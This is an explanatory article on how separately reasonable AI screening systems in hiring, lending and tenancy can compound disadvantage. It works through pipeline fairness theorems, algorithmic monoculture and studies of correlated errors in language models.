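# How AI decision systems that are each reasonable can compound harm to the same people

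## What does it mean for reasonable decisions to compound?

Employers, lenders and landlords now use software for much of their initial sorting of applicants. A woman who moves to a new city might encounter three such systems within a month. The firm she wants to work for uses a hiring screen, which rates her application before any recruiter opens it. A bank checks her credit score, a number that estimates how likely she is to repay a debt, before deciding whether to issue her a card. A letting agent buys a tenant check, which combines her credit record with other data, such as criminal records, to produce a recommendation for the landlord. A different organisation runs each system, and each may have good evidence that its own works. She can still finish the month without a job, a card or a flat, and one refusal may contribute to the next.

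Decisions compound when rules that each look acceptable alone combine to burden the same people repeatedly. The conditions for this are common. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Many of these employers buy from the same few vendors. How often the combination causes harm is harder to establish, partly because hardly anyone can follow one person through several firms' systems.

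### What a single system has to get right

A decision rule is reasonable in isolation if it meets the usual tests of accuracy, fairness and legality when examined on its own. The phrase broadens the term "fair in isolation", which *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) uses for a classifier that satisfies a chosen definition of fairness when no other system is involved.

In a typical screen, a model turns information about the applicant into a score, and the organisation compares the score with a threshold, the lowest score it will accept. The hiring vendor pymetrics, whose records Bommasani and colleagues obtained, had applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and appetite for risk. For each job, it trained a model on the gameplay of at least 50 people already doing that job. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the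 standard threshold was 0.5. The employer saw "recommend" for applicants above the threshold and "do not recommend" for those below it. In high-volume hiring, "do not recommend" usually meant that no human looked further.

The share of a group that gets through is the group's selection rate. Among pymetrics applicants who reported their race, the rate was 58.3% for White applicants, the highest of the four largest groups, and 52.5% for Black applicants. Dividing a group's rate by the highest group's rate gives the impact ratio, here about 0.90. (That figure pools every employer and every job, and pooling can hide large gaps in particular jobs.)

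Under the four-fifths rule, US federal enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a selection process that works to a group's disadvantage. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sets out this rule of thumb in *Information on impact* (2010), which is part of guidelines that date from 1978. A smaller gap between groups can still count against an employer if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few applicants. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) criticize machine-learning researchers for giving the rule far more weight than the law does.

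The four-fifths rule may also be rescinded. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the commission planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. The proposal has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act would stay in force, and workers could still use it to challenge practices with a disparate impact. Whatever its legal standing, the four-fifths rule remains a convenient yardstick for the arithmetic that follows.

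### Three screens that each pass

Suppose three screens each select 60% of group A and 51% of group B. Each has an impact ratio of 0.51 / 0.60 = 0.85, so each passes the four-fifths rule.

Suppose that a person must pass all three screens, and that within each group the results are independent, so passing one screen makes a person no more or less likely to pass the next. Of 1,000 people in group A, 600 pass the first screen, 360 also pass the second, and 216 pass all three. For 1,000 people in group B, the numbers are 510, about 260 and about 133. The impact ratio for the whole sequence is 133 / 216, or about 0.61. It had already fallen below 0.8 after the second screen, to 0.72. Each screen has the same impact ratio, 0.85, but the ratios multiply across the sequence, and 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.61.

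The result assumes that the person needs to pass all three screens and that the screens are independent. But a job seeker who applies to three employers needs only one of them to accept, and three screens might all select exactly the same people. The table gives the share of each group that gets what it needed.

| Passes needed | Relation between the screens | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
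| All three | Independent | 21.6% | 13.3% | 0.61 |
| All three | Select the same people | 60% | 51% | 0.85 |
| Any one | Independent | 93.6% | 88.2% | 0.94 |
| Any one | Select the same people | 60% | 51% | 0.85 |

Overlap between the screens helps people who must pass all of them and hurts people who need to pass only one, such as job seekers. With independent screens, about 12% of job seekers in group B get no acceptances; with identical screens, 49% get none. For group A, the share rises from about 6% to 40%. Real systems presumably fall between these extremes, so no one can say how much harm a set of rules does without knowing how the rules connect and how much their errors overlap.

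An employer that ran all three screens for one job would be accountable for the combined figure of 0.61. The EEOC guidelines apply a "bottom line" test to the total selection process for a job, and if the total shows adverse impact, the employer should then evaluate the separate parts. But if the screens belong to an employer, a bank and a landlord, there is no total selection process under the guidelines, and nobody has the duty, or usually the data, to calculate the combined figure. Checking each screen separately is not enough. Dwork and Ilvento concluded that tests of individual components cannot safely show that a system is fair or unfair without an understanding of the whole.

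### Four routes to compounding

The three-screen example shows one way for harm to build up. There are at least three others, and they call for different evidence.

1. In a pipeline, a person must pass each stage to reach the next, so modest gaps at each stage multiply into a large one at the end.
2. Separate systems can make the same errors, for instance because firms buy from one vendor or train on the same data, so a person whom one system misjudges is likely to meet the same misjudgement elsewhere.
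3. In carry-over, one system's decision, or its consequences, becomes an input to another system's decision about the same person, as when a tenant check draws on a credit score and takes in whatever was wrong with it.
4. In a feedback loop, decisions shape the data from which a system later learns, as when a lender that refuses a certain kind of applicant never collects the repayments that might have proved the refusals wrong.

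A single case can involve several of these. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a mortgage lender who consults an applicant's FICO score, a common US credit score. Earlier loan decisions helped set that score, and the lenders who made those decisions had also consulted it. This is carry-over within one person's record, and it happens without retraining a model. If a lender then trains a new model on the resulting loans, the effect spreads to strangers who resemble the applicant.

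### The same group or the same person

People who worry about compounding are often thinking of one of two harms. Either the same group does worse in every decision, or the same individual does.

Disparities between groups and repeated rejection of the same people can each occur without the other. Three employers might all be somewhat harder on group B but reject different members of it. Everyone in the group then has a lower chance at each job, but few are rejected by all three. Alternatively, three employers might all reject the same people, drawn evenly from every group. Those people would have no job, but comparing selection rates across groups would reveal no disparity.

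*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second harm with ten excellent candidates and three hiring firms. If every firm wrongly rejects the same two candidates, each firm has an error rate of 20%, and those two people have no offers. If each firm wrongly rejects a different pair, the error rate is still 20%, but everyone has at least one offer. An auditor looking at only one firm could not tell the two situations apart. The difference matters greatly to the candidates, because a first offer is usually worth much more than a second.

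Systemic rejection occurs when every system a person applies to rejects them. Some of it will happen by chance, so researchers compare it with an independence baseline, the rate expected if each system kept its usual rejection rate but decided independently of the others. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses this comparison to measure what it calls outcome homogenization, the tendency of the same people to get the same result everywhere. The measure is the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person, divided by the rate expected under independence. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance. In the example of the ten candidates, if the firms made their decisions independently, all three would reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of candidates. If they all reject the same two, the observed rate is 20% and the measure is 25.

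Their group version of the measure uses each group's average failure rate in place of individual outcomes. If the ten candidates come from two groups of five, and each group contains one of the two whom everyone rejects, both groups have a 20% failure rate at every firm. The group measure is then exactly 1, while the individual measure remains 25. The researchers found a similar but much less extreme pattern when they trained models on US census data to predict employment, income and health insurance. The models' errors clustered on the same individuals more than on the same racial groups, and the group measure stayed close to 1. These were benchmark experiments with no real decisions at stake, but they are a good reason to doubt that a group-by-group fairness check will find the people whom every system fails.

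(The "individual fairness" that Dwork and Ilvento study is something else again. It requires that a system give similar people similar chances. A set of systems could all meet that standard and still reject the same person every time.)

A high rate of systemic rejection does not prove that anyone was wronged. As the 2022 paper acknowledges, a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam should expect every law firm to refuse them. Scarcity also limits what better algorithms can do. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people go without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm. On that view, the table above overstates the case for variety, because a fixed threshold lets independent screens accept more candidates than there may be jobs. This objection is strong for hiring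 but weaker for credit scores and benefits checks, where approving one person need not mean rejecting another.

Both kinds of compounding differ from the more familiar problem of a single biased system in wide use. The writer Cathy O'Neil described Kyle Behm, whose job applications were repeatedly rejected. As Hedden and Raghavan recount it, he eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it. The repetition made the harm much worse, but if that account is right, the algorithm was already objectionable at the first employer, and an audit there could in principle have caught it. Likewise, the fault in the facial recognition system that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used to spot suspected shoplifters could be seen without studying how systems interact. Chien and colleagues report that it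 produced more than 900 match alerts in five days for one enrolled image, and that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. The difficult cases are those in which each system would pass such an audit.

### Where the idea comes from

Three lines of research address how reasonable decisions compound. The oldest is sociological work on cumulative disadvantage, in which early losses make later ones more likely or more damaging, so gaps between people or groups grow over time. The second is computer science research on composition, the combining of several decision rules into one process. Bower and colleagues asked in 2017 how fairness carries through a pipeline, and a year later Dwork and Ilvento proved that components that are fair in isolation can form an unfair whole. They also showed that careful design can sometimes build a fair system from parts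 that seem unfair. The third line began in 2021 with Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, which analysed monoculture, a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The paper focused on how good the decisions were for the firms, and mentioned the applicant locked out of a whole market only as a common worry. Bommasani and colleagues made that applicant their main concern in 2022 and extended the term to cover similar algorithms. Raghavan has since become one of the more careful critics of this worry, as co-author of the 2026 paper with Hedden.

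## How can steps that are each fair make an unfair sequence?

The three screens in the earlier example each favoured one group a little, and the gaps multiplied. A sequence can also be unfair even when every step meets a strict definition of fairness, with no gap between the groups. Computer scientists have identified several ways this can happen, most of them since 2017.

Most of these results rely on one of two definitions. One is individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and four co-authors proposed in 2011. It uses a distance to measure how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 if they are equally suited to 1 if they have nothing in common. A rule is individually fair if any two people's chances of acceptance differ by no more than the distance between them. Two equally qualified applicants must have the same chance, and the chances of two applicants at a distance of 0.1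 may differ by at most 10 percentage points. The definition is hard to apply because someone has to supply the distances.

Equal opportunity, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, requires a decision rule to give qualified members of every group the same chance of acceptance. An organisation can check this from its records, as long as it can tell who was qualified.

### Two fair rules that compete for one person

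The simplest failure involves two unrelated rules. Dwork and Ilvento illustrate it with online advertising. A grocery delivery service and a tech employer compete for the only advertising slot on a web page. Each bids with a probability that depends on the visitor. Suppose the grocer always outbids the employer, so the grocer's ad appears whenever both bid.

Suppose the grocer bids for a visitor with probability p and the employer independently bids with probability p'. The visitor sees the job ad only if the employer bids and the grocer does not, which has probability (1 − p)p'.

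Suppose two visitors are equally qualified for the job, and the employer treats them identically, with p' = 0.5 for both. The grocer bids for the first visitor, a new parent with a lot to buy, with p = 0.8, and for the second with p = 0.2. The grocer's rule is also fair if the visitors' interest in groceries really differs that much. The first visitor sees the job ad with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the second is four times as likely to see it.

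Whatever the exact numbers, the difference between the two visitors' chances is p' times the difference between their values of p, so it is above zero whenever the employer bids at all and the grocer prefers one of them. Individual fairness requires it to be zero, because the visitors are equally qualified. This proves the simple case of the first theorem in the 2018 paper. The full theorem shows that for any two tasks with non-trivial distances, and any method of choosing between competing bids, including a random one, some individually fair rules become unfair when combined. It doesn't show that every pair of fair rules does. Dwork and Ilvento argue that the problem is common in practice, and cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker in which an ad meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because of high demand for some groups' attention.

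An employer who tries to fix the problem can make it harder to see. Suppose the job ad reaches too few women because household-goods advertisers outbid the employer for new mothers. If the employer then bids more for women in general, the ad reaches more women without young children, and the overall figures for men and women come into line. New mothers still don't see the ad, because the household-goods advertisers still outbid the employer for them. A check by gender would show nothing wrong, and the employer may have no data on who is a parent and may not be allowed to collect any.

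Dwork and Ilvento also give a remedy, which they call RandomizeThenClassify. The platform first picks one of the tasks at random, using the same odds for every visitor, and then runs only that task's rule. With even odds, both visitors in the example see the job ad with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The platform can do this without the advertisers coordinating or changing their rules. But fewer ads appear, which a platform that depends on advertising is unlikely to welcome. The slot was originally empty 10% of the time for the first visitor and 40% for the second. Under RandomizeThenClassify, it is empty 35% and 65% of the time.

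### Which outcome should be fair?

The same paper considers people who apply to several places and need only one acceptance. In its college admissions example, each student has a qualification between 0 and 1, and the distance between two students is the difference between their qualifications. A set of colleges satisfies what Dwork and Ilvento call OR fairness if each student's chance of getting into at least one college is individually fair with respect to this distance. When the colleges decide independently, that chance is 1 minus the product of the student's chances of rejection at each college.

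Two students at a distance of 0.1 might apply to the same five colleges, each of which independently admits the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2. Every college is individually fair. The first student gets into at least one college with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the second with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. That gap is 26 percentage points, while the definition allows only 10. Adding more colleges eventually narrows the gap. With 30, the chances are about 96% and almost 100%, but few students apply to that many.

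Dwork and Ilvento proved that a set of individually fair colleges can violate OR fairness even if all students apply to all of them. They also found that if a set of colleges satisfies OR fairness and gives every student at least an even chance of being accepted somewhere, adding another fair college preserves OR fairness as long as that college also gives every student at least an even chance. Selective colleges don't give every student that chance.

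Judging whether the admissions system is fair therefore requires first deciding which outcome matters. A student might care about getting into one particular college, getting in anywhere, or getting in somewhere with enough financial aid to attend. The five colleges are fair on the first outcome but unfair on the second. The third requires both admission and aid from the same college, which bases admission on academic ability and aid on financial need. An auditor who chose the outcome after seeing the results could often find one that made the system look fair.

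Group averages can also mislead here. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of acceptance at each attempt, while half of group A has a 50% chance and the other half is certain to succeed. Both groups average 75%. If everyone applies twice and needs one acceptance, group B's rate rises to 93.75% but group A's rises only to 87.5%, so the groups now fail a test of parity. Yet individuals' chances have moved closer together, since the lowest has risen from 50% to 75% and the highest is still 100%. Dwork and Ilvento treat this failure of group parity as a technicality.

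Having more places to apply can also help a disadvantaged group, which counts against the more pessimistic reading of these theorems. In *Systemic Fairness*, Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad (2023) simulated a loan market in which one group started with lower average creditworthiness. Among creditworthy applicants, adding a second lender narrowed the gap between the two groups' chances of getting a loan. In a simulation with 20 lenders, the gap was small when everyone applied to all 20, and it widened when members of the disadvantaged group applied to only three. The lenders in these simulations estimated creditworthiness separately, so the result may not hold for lenders that share a model.

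### Fair stages in a hiring pipeline

In 2017, Bower and colleagues studied the shortest pipeline, with one stage for choosing whom to interview and another for choosing whom to hire. They used a looser form of equal opportunity that allows a deliberate boost for a minority group. A stage has a factor of 1 + ε if qualified members of the minority are at least 1 + ε times as likely to pass as qualified members of the majority. A factor of 1 is ordinary equal opportunity.

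A qualified person's chance of being hired is the chance of getting an interview times the chance of getting the job after an interview, so the factors multiply, as the three screens' impact ratios did. If the factors at the two stages are 1 + ε and 1 + δ, the minority's overall chance is at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's.

The toy example has 100 applicants, 90 from the majority and 10 from the minority. The same proportion of each group is qualified. The company interviews 20 people and hires two. The table gives the expected numbers for four combinations of factors.

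| Interview factor | Hiring factor | Interviewed (majority, minority) | Hired (majority, minority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 15, 5 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 18, 2 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 15, 5 | 1.8, 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 19.3, 0.7 | 1.8, 0.2 |

A boost has the same effect on hiring at either stage, and a bias at one stage can cancel a boost at the other. In the last two rows, neither stage is fair, but the whole process is, because each group ends up with 2% of its applicants hired. But if the first stage lets through only one or two people from the minority, the second can hire only those people. Bower and colleagues concluded that getting the first stage right is important.

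The multiplication also assumes that both factors describe people who are qualified for the job. Real pipelines often break this assumption, because the screener may be looking for something else, such as a good résumé. Suppose each group contains 100 people who could do the job well. In group A, 80 of them have a résumé that meets the screener's standard. In group B, only 40 do, because fewer of them had advice on how to write one. The screener passes everyone whose résumé meets the standard, and the manager hires every capable person she interviews. Each stage satisfies equal opportunity by its own standard, but 80% of the capable people in group A get the job, compared with 40% in group B.

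When one company runs both stages, it can at least try to make the screener select for what the manager wants. Separate organisations have little reason to align their criteria, and the qualification that matters to one may be only loosely related to the one that matters to the next.

Tests can also be less accurate for one group than for another. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) considers two equally skilled groups that take the same tests and face the same pass mark. It proves that if the tests are noisier for one group, the two groups cannot have equal error rates. Suppose candidates must pass three tests, and each test is wrong 10% of the time for the first group and 30% of the time for the second. A skilled candidate has a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing all three in the first group, but only a 34% chance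 (0.7³) in the second. Unskilled candidates from the second group are also more likely to pass all three (2.7% against 0.1%). An employer may then have to dismiss more of the people it hires from that group, and may wrongly conclude that the group is less skilled.

Giving the second group more tests can correct this. In the version of the model with normally distributed scores, the number of tests has to rise in proportion to the variance of the noise, so a group with twice the variance needs twice as many. The extra tests cost the employer money and take more of the candidates' time, and the employer has to give up the idea that everyone should go through the same process.

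In many real selections, unlike the cases so far, a person's result also depends on the other candidates. If a firm interviews people in the order they apply and stops when it has filled the post, friends of existing staff have an advantage because they hear about the job first. Dwork and Ilvento showed that shuffling the applicants before applying a fair rule removes this advantage.

Shuffling does not help when the later stage compares people with whoever else got through. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, gave the example of a company that hires teams and later promotes the best performer in each. Equally good candidates may be equally likely to join a team, but if the company places each minority candidate with a more experienced majority colleague, the minority candidates will rarely be promoted. The company might do this out of malice or to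 give them a mentor. Either way, both stages are fair when examined separately.

When the same person faces several fair decisions about the same task, unfairness grows gradually with the number of decisions, but when the second stage depends on who else is present, two stages are enough to make it arbitrarily large. Dwork and colleagues also found that giving similar candidates similar chances of ending up in each kind of team prevents this. The first stage's designers then need to know only the range of rules the later stage might use, so a company can still change its promotion or pay policy within that range.

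### Why a balanced shortlist may not lead to balanced hiring

The theorems establish what can happen but give little indication of how large the effects are in practice. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) provides the best evidence on their size. It studies a common policy in which a screening algorithm shortlists equal numbers of men and women and a manager then chooses from the shortlist. US law forbids hiring quotas, so companies that want a more diverse workforce tend to intervene at the shortlist.

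Suppose women are a minority of the applicants, and that men and women are equally good on average. To shortlist equal numbers, the algorithm has to set a lower threshold for women, so the women on the shortlist have lower average scores than the men. Who gets hired then depends on how closely the manager's judgement matches the algorithm's. If the two are unrelated, the women's lower scores don't affect the manager's choice, and half of those hired will be women. If the two agree perfectly, the manager ranks the additional women below the men, and the balanced shortlist has no effect on who gets the job. The manager in this model applies the same standard to everyone, but a company that saw the proportion of women fall after the shortlist could easily, and wrongly, blame the manager for bias.

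To estimate how much real screeners and managers agree, Parasurama and Ipeirotis used 799,108 applications for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. A typical job attracted 233 applicants, of whom about 36 passed the screening and seven passed the first interview. The records contained decisions but no scores, so the researchers trained one model to predict from a résumé who would pass the screening and another to predict who would pass the first interview. They then measured the correlation between the two models' scores for each job.

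The average correlation was 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was higher in finance (0.49) and engineering (0.45) than in legal and public relations jobs (0.35), perhaps because a résumé is better evidence of technical skill. The researchers used these correlations to simulate a balanced shortlist for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. Women made up 31% of the applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of those who passed the manager's stage. In engineering, the shares were 23%, 50% and 36%.

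The policy kept about half of its effect, which is much better than the worst case in the theory but well short of parity. These numbers come from a simulation, and no company changed its shortlists to test them. The second model also predicted managers' decisions fairly weakly, and the simulation assumed that managers would not respond to the policy by changing their behaviour.

Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose a complementary screening rule. It still shortlists equal numbers of men and women with high screening scores, but it also predicts how the manager will rate each candidate and makes the predicted ratings of the shortlisted men and women as close as possible. The women it selects therefore have a better chance at the next stage. In simulations comparing seven screening methods, this rule led to the highest proportion of women among those hired, with little loss in the quality of hires.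 The result for quality was the least certain, because the data did not include job performance and the researchers had to generate it artificially.

One of the other methods, demographic parity, slightly reduced the number of women hired. It requires the proportion of women on the shortlist to match their proportion among applicants. The companies' recruiters had been shortlisting women at a higher rate than men, so the rule lowered women's share of the shortlist.

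Better hires are another reason to use complementary screening, separate from diversity. Two equally accurate assessments contain more information together when they make different mistakes. An algorithm that disagrees more with the manager should therefore lead to better hires, as long as its accuracy stays the same. Managers may be hard to persuade, since many expect a screening tool to copy their judgement.

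### Fair at every stage, or only at the end?

A regulator could respond to all this by requiring fairness at every stage. If every stage is exactly fair by the same standard, the whole pipeline is fair too. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, proved this for equal opportunity and for demographic parity, and then asked what the requirement costs. (The résumé example escapes the proof because its two stages use different standards.)

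They measured the cost in precision, the proportion of selected candidates who turn out to be good. Their "price of local fairness" is the best precision achievable when only the final selection has to be fair, divided by the best achievable when every stage has to be. In theory the price has an upper limit: if the process selects 30% of candidates, for example, it cannot exceed 3.33. In two-stage experiments on three standard datasets, covering income, credit and criminal reoffending, it reached 1.6. At that price, fairness at every stage loses 37.5% of the achievable precision. (The paper describes this as a 60% reduction, but 60% is how much higher the other figure is.)

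Requiring fairness only at the end can allow large disparities at earlier stages, and fair final totals would be little comfort to the people rejected there. In some of the experiments, the most precise process that met this requirement had first-stage selection rates that differed between groups by as much as 60 percentage points.

Large losses in candidate quality and large first-stage unfairness seldom occurred together. When group membership was known from the start, requiring fairness at every stage usually lowered the quality of the selected candidates only slightly. When it was known only from the second stage, that requirement lowered quality more, but a process that was fair at the end also tended to be nearly fair at the first stage. Emelianov and colleagues therefore suggest either requiring a fair first stage or hiding group membership during it. Their model assumes perfect knowledge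 of how candidates' characteristics relate to their quality, which no employer has.

*Multi Stage Screening* (Blum, Stangl and Vakilian, 2022) gives an example of a fair sequence made of unfair steps. Two tests come before an expensive final interview. For group A, the first test passes three quarters of qualified applicants and no unqualified ones, while the second is no better than a coin toss. For group B, the tests are reversed. The sensible policy uses only the test that works for each group. At the first stage, everyone in group B advances, along with the members of group A who pass. At the second, all the remaining members of group A advance, along with the members of group B who pass. Each stage favours one group, but 75% of the qualified people in both groups get an interview, and no unqualified people do.

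Now suppose a regulator demands equal opportunity at each stage. The first test stops a quarter of the qualified people in group A, so the company has to hold back a quarter of group B at random. At the second stage, it has to hold back a quarter of group A in the same way. Only 56% of qualified people in each group now reach the interview (0.75 × 0.75). Everyone interviewed is still qualified, so the interviews are no less efficient. Blum and colleagues proved more generally that equal opportunity at every stage need not reduce precision, but it can reduce the number of qualified people who get through.

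Equalized odds is a stricter rule and does more damage. It requires qualified people to pass at the same rate in every group, and unqualified people to do so as well. The first test cannot distinguish qualified from unqualified people in group B, so the company is not allowed to distinguish them in group A either. At the second stage, the test cannot distinguish them in group A, so the company is not allowed to distinguish them in group B. The company can therefore comply at both stages only by ignoring both tests.

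All of these solutions require the company to know each applicant's group and to treat the groups differently. Blum and colleagues also studied policies that apply the same rule to everyone. These can be much worse, and in some cases the only fair one is to skip the tests and interview every applicant.

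## Why would separate systems reject the same person?

Someone who needs only one acceptance is worse off when the systems she applies to make the same mistakes. Even before employers had software, hiring managers at different firms often turned down the same people, because their firms needed the same skills or the managers shared prejudices. But they never agreed completely. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) cite a study by Kline and others in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions. A Black applicant who met that bias at one firm could expect better treatment at many others.

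Software can remove this variety when firms buy from the same vendor, train on the same data or build on the same underlying model. Firms that share none of these may still end up with similar systems, because they are all trying to predict the same thing.

### Shared vendors, data and models

The simplest reason is that firms share a vendor. If every firm runs the same program with the same criteria, an applicant gets the same answer everywhere. The hiring vendor HireVue reported in 2021 that 700 companies used it, including over 30% of the Fortune 100. Few markets are this uniform, since vendors can adapt their models for each client and employers can add their own information.

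Shared training data can have a similar effect even when each firm builds its own model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes how this happens when the data omit a small group of qualified people. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is creditworthy but has an unusual background, and that a lender trains its model on 1,000 past cases. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the data include no such person. The data then contain no evidence that these people repay, and the model may refuse them all. If five lenders train on the same 1,000 cases, the chance that all five models have this gap is still 37%. If each lender collects its own 1,000 cases, the chance falls to about 0.7%.

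Retraining the model on the same data will not fill this kind of gap, but it can help with errors caused by randomness in training.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared data has this effect. For each dataset, they trained two or three models to make different predictions about the same people, such as whether a borrower was a good risk and whether the loan was a large one. In one version, all the models learned from the same records, while in the other, each learned from a separate random batch of the same size. Across three datasets and four types of model, every model failed the same person more often, in general, when the models shared records. The average error rates were almost identical in the two versions, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

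In some runs, though, the models with separate batches overlapped as much or more. The separate batches also came from the same population, so firms with data from different populations would presumably differ more.

A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to many different tasks. Bommasani and colleagues predicted that systems built on the same foundation model would fail the same people more often. They tested this with image classifiers that predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some classifiers were built on CLIP, a foundation model for images, and others were trained from scratch. Contrary to the prediction, the failures of the classifiers trained from scratch overlapped the most. The researchers guess that these classifiers learned quirks of that one collection of photographs, and that CLIP's much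 broader training guarded against this.

Among the classifiers that did use CLIP, the overlap was greater when developers left the model unchanged and only fitted a simple classifier on top than when they retrained the whole model. Experiments with the language model RoBERTa showed the same pattern. So sharing a foundation model does not reliably make outcomes more alike, and the effect depends on how developers adapt the model. These results may not apply to hiring, though, because spotting necklaces is a very different task and the language models that employers now use need much less adaptation.

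### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

An employer might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a different company's language model from the one its competitors use. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how different these models really are. They took the answers of 71 models from one public leaderboard and 349 from another, and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. (Two accurate models will naturally agree on the right answers.)

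On the first leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models that both missed a question would give the same wrong answer a third of the time if they chose among those options at random. The models actually did so 60% of the time. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although there is no publicly stated connection between them.

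Models from the same company tended to match more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is the best evidence that similar goals can be enough to produce similar errors. It also suggests that the problem may grow as models improve, though the models in this study are much weaker than today's best.

Some of the agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed both leaderboards with an allowance for each question's difficulty, and much of the excess agreement disappeared. But they could infer difficulty only from how many models got a question wrong, so their correction can hide a blind spot that the models share. The distinction makes little difference to an applicant whose résumé is hard for every model to assess, because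 she gets no interviews either way.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated markets in which up to 20 firms advertised the same job, each using a randomly chosen model and interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had picked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews (0.75²⁰). With the language models, about 20% had none. If all the firms had used the same model, 75% would have had none, so using different models greatly reduced the shared rejections but still left many. Some of the applicants without interviews were probably a poor fit for the job.

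*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion. It tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models resembled one another, but a person rarely faced exclusion with no recourse. Changing the prompt alone introduced some variety, even with a single model. These results may not conflict with those of Kim and colleagues, because each firm in their simulation turned away three quarters of its applicants, which makes repeated rejection much more likely.

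In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the stage of training at which language models become alike. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then use post-training to make it follow instructions and give useful answers. The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models from ten providers. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented job candidates, across 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest different races, genders and ages. They counted this candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other candidate more than half the time.

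This happened to 5.6% of candidates with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained models. If each model had favoured one of the two at random, the rate would have been about 1%.

Much of the increase probably reflects better judgement. Measures of how well candidates' qualifications matched the job explained 16.5% of the variation in the post-trained models' choices, up from 9.3% for the base models. But after post-training, eight of the ten models also became harder on older candidates, and all ten favoured younger ones to some degree. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. An older applicant who tried a firm using a different provider's model would probably face the same preference.

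The models were fairly small and were given short profiles rather than full résumés. The cause of their shared bias is also uncertain. Intermediate versions of one model suggest that the bias arose when developers trained it on example answers, and many developers use the same public collections of such answers.

### How two sensible firms can both lose

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, explains why firms may use a shared algorithm even though they would share its mistakes. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and neither knows how good the candidates are. Each firm can rank them using either its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it. The firms hire in a random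 order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are ordinary. The algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate first 70% of the time and last 30% of the time. Each firm's own evaluator ranks her first 50% of the time and last otherwise. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

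| | Rival uses the algorithm | Rival uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 35% | 52.5% |
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Whatever its rival does, a firm has a better chance of hiring the outstanding candidate if it uses the algorithm, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring her, compared with 37.5% if both had kept their own evaluators. Their chances are lower because both firms miss her whenever the algorithm is wrong, which is 30% of the time, while two independent evaluators are both wrong only 25% of the time.

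Each firm reasonably chose the more accurate tool, and would choose it again even if it knew what the other firm had chosen.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, however accurate human evaluators are, some more accurate algorithm leads to this result if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either ranking must be better, on average, than its second choice. A firm that hires second then does better by using a new independent ranking than by hiring the runner-up on its rival's list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking, which is more likely to leave good candidates available.

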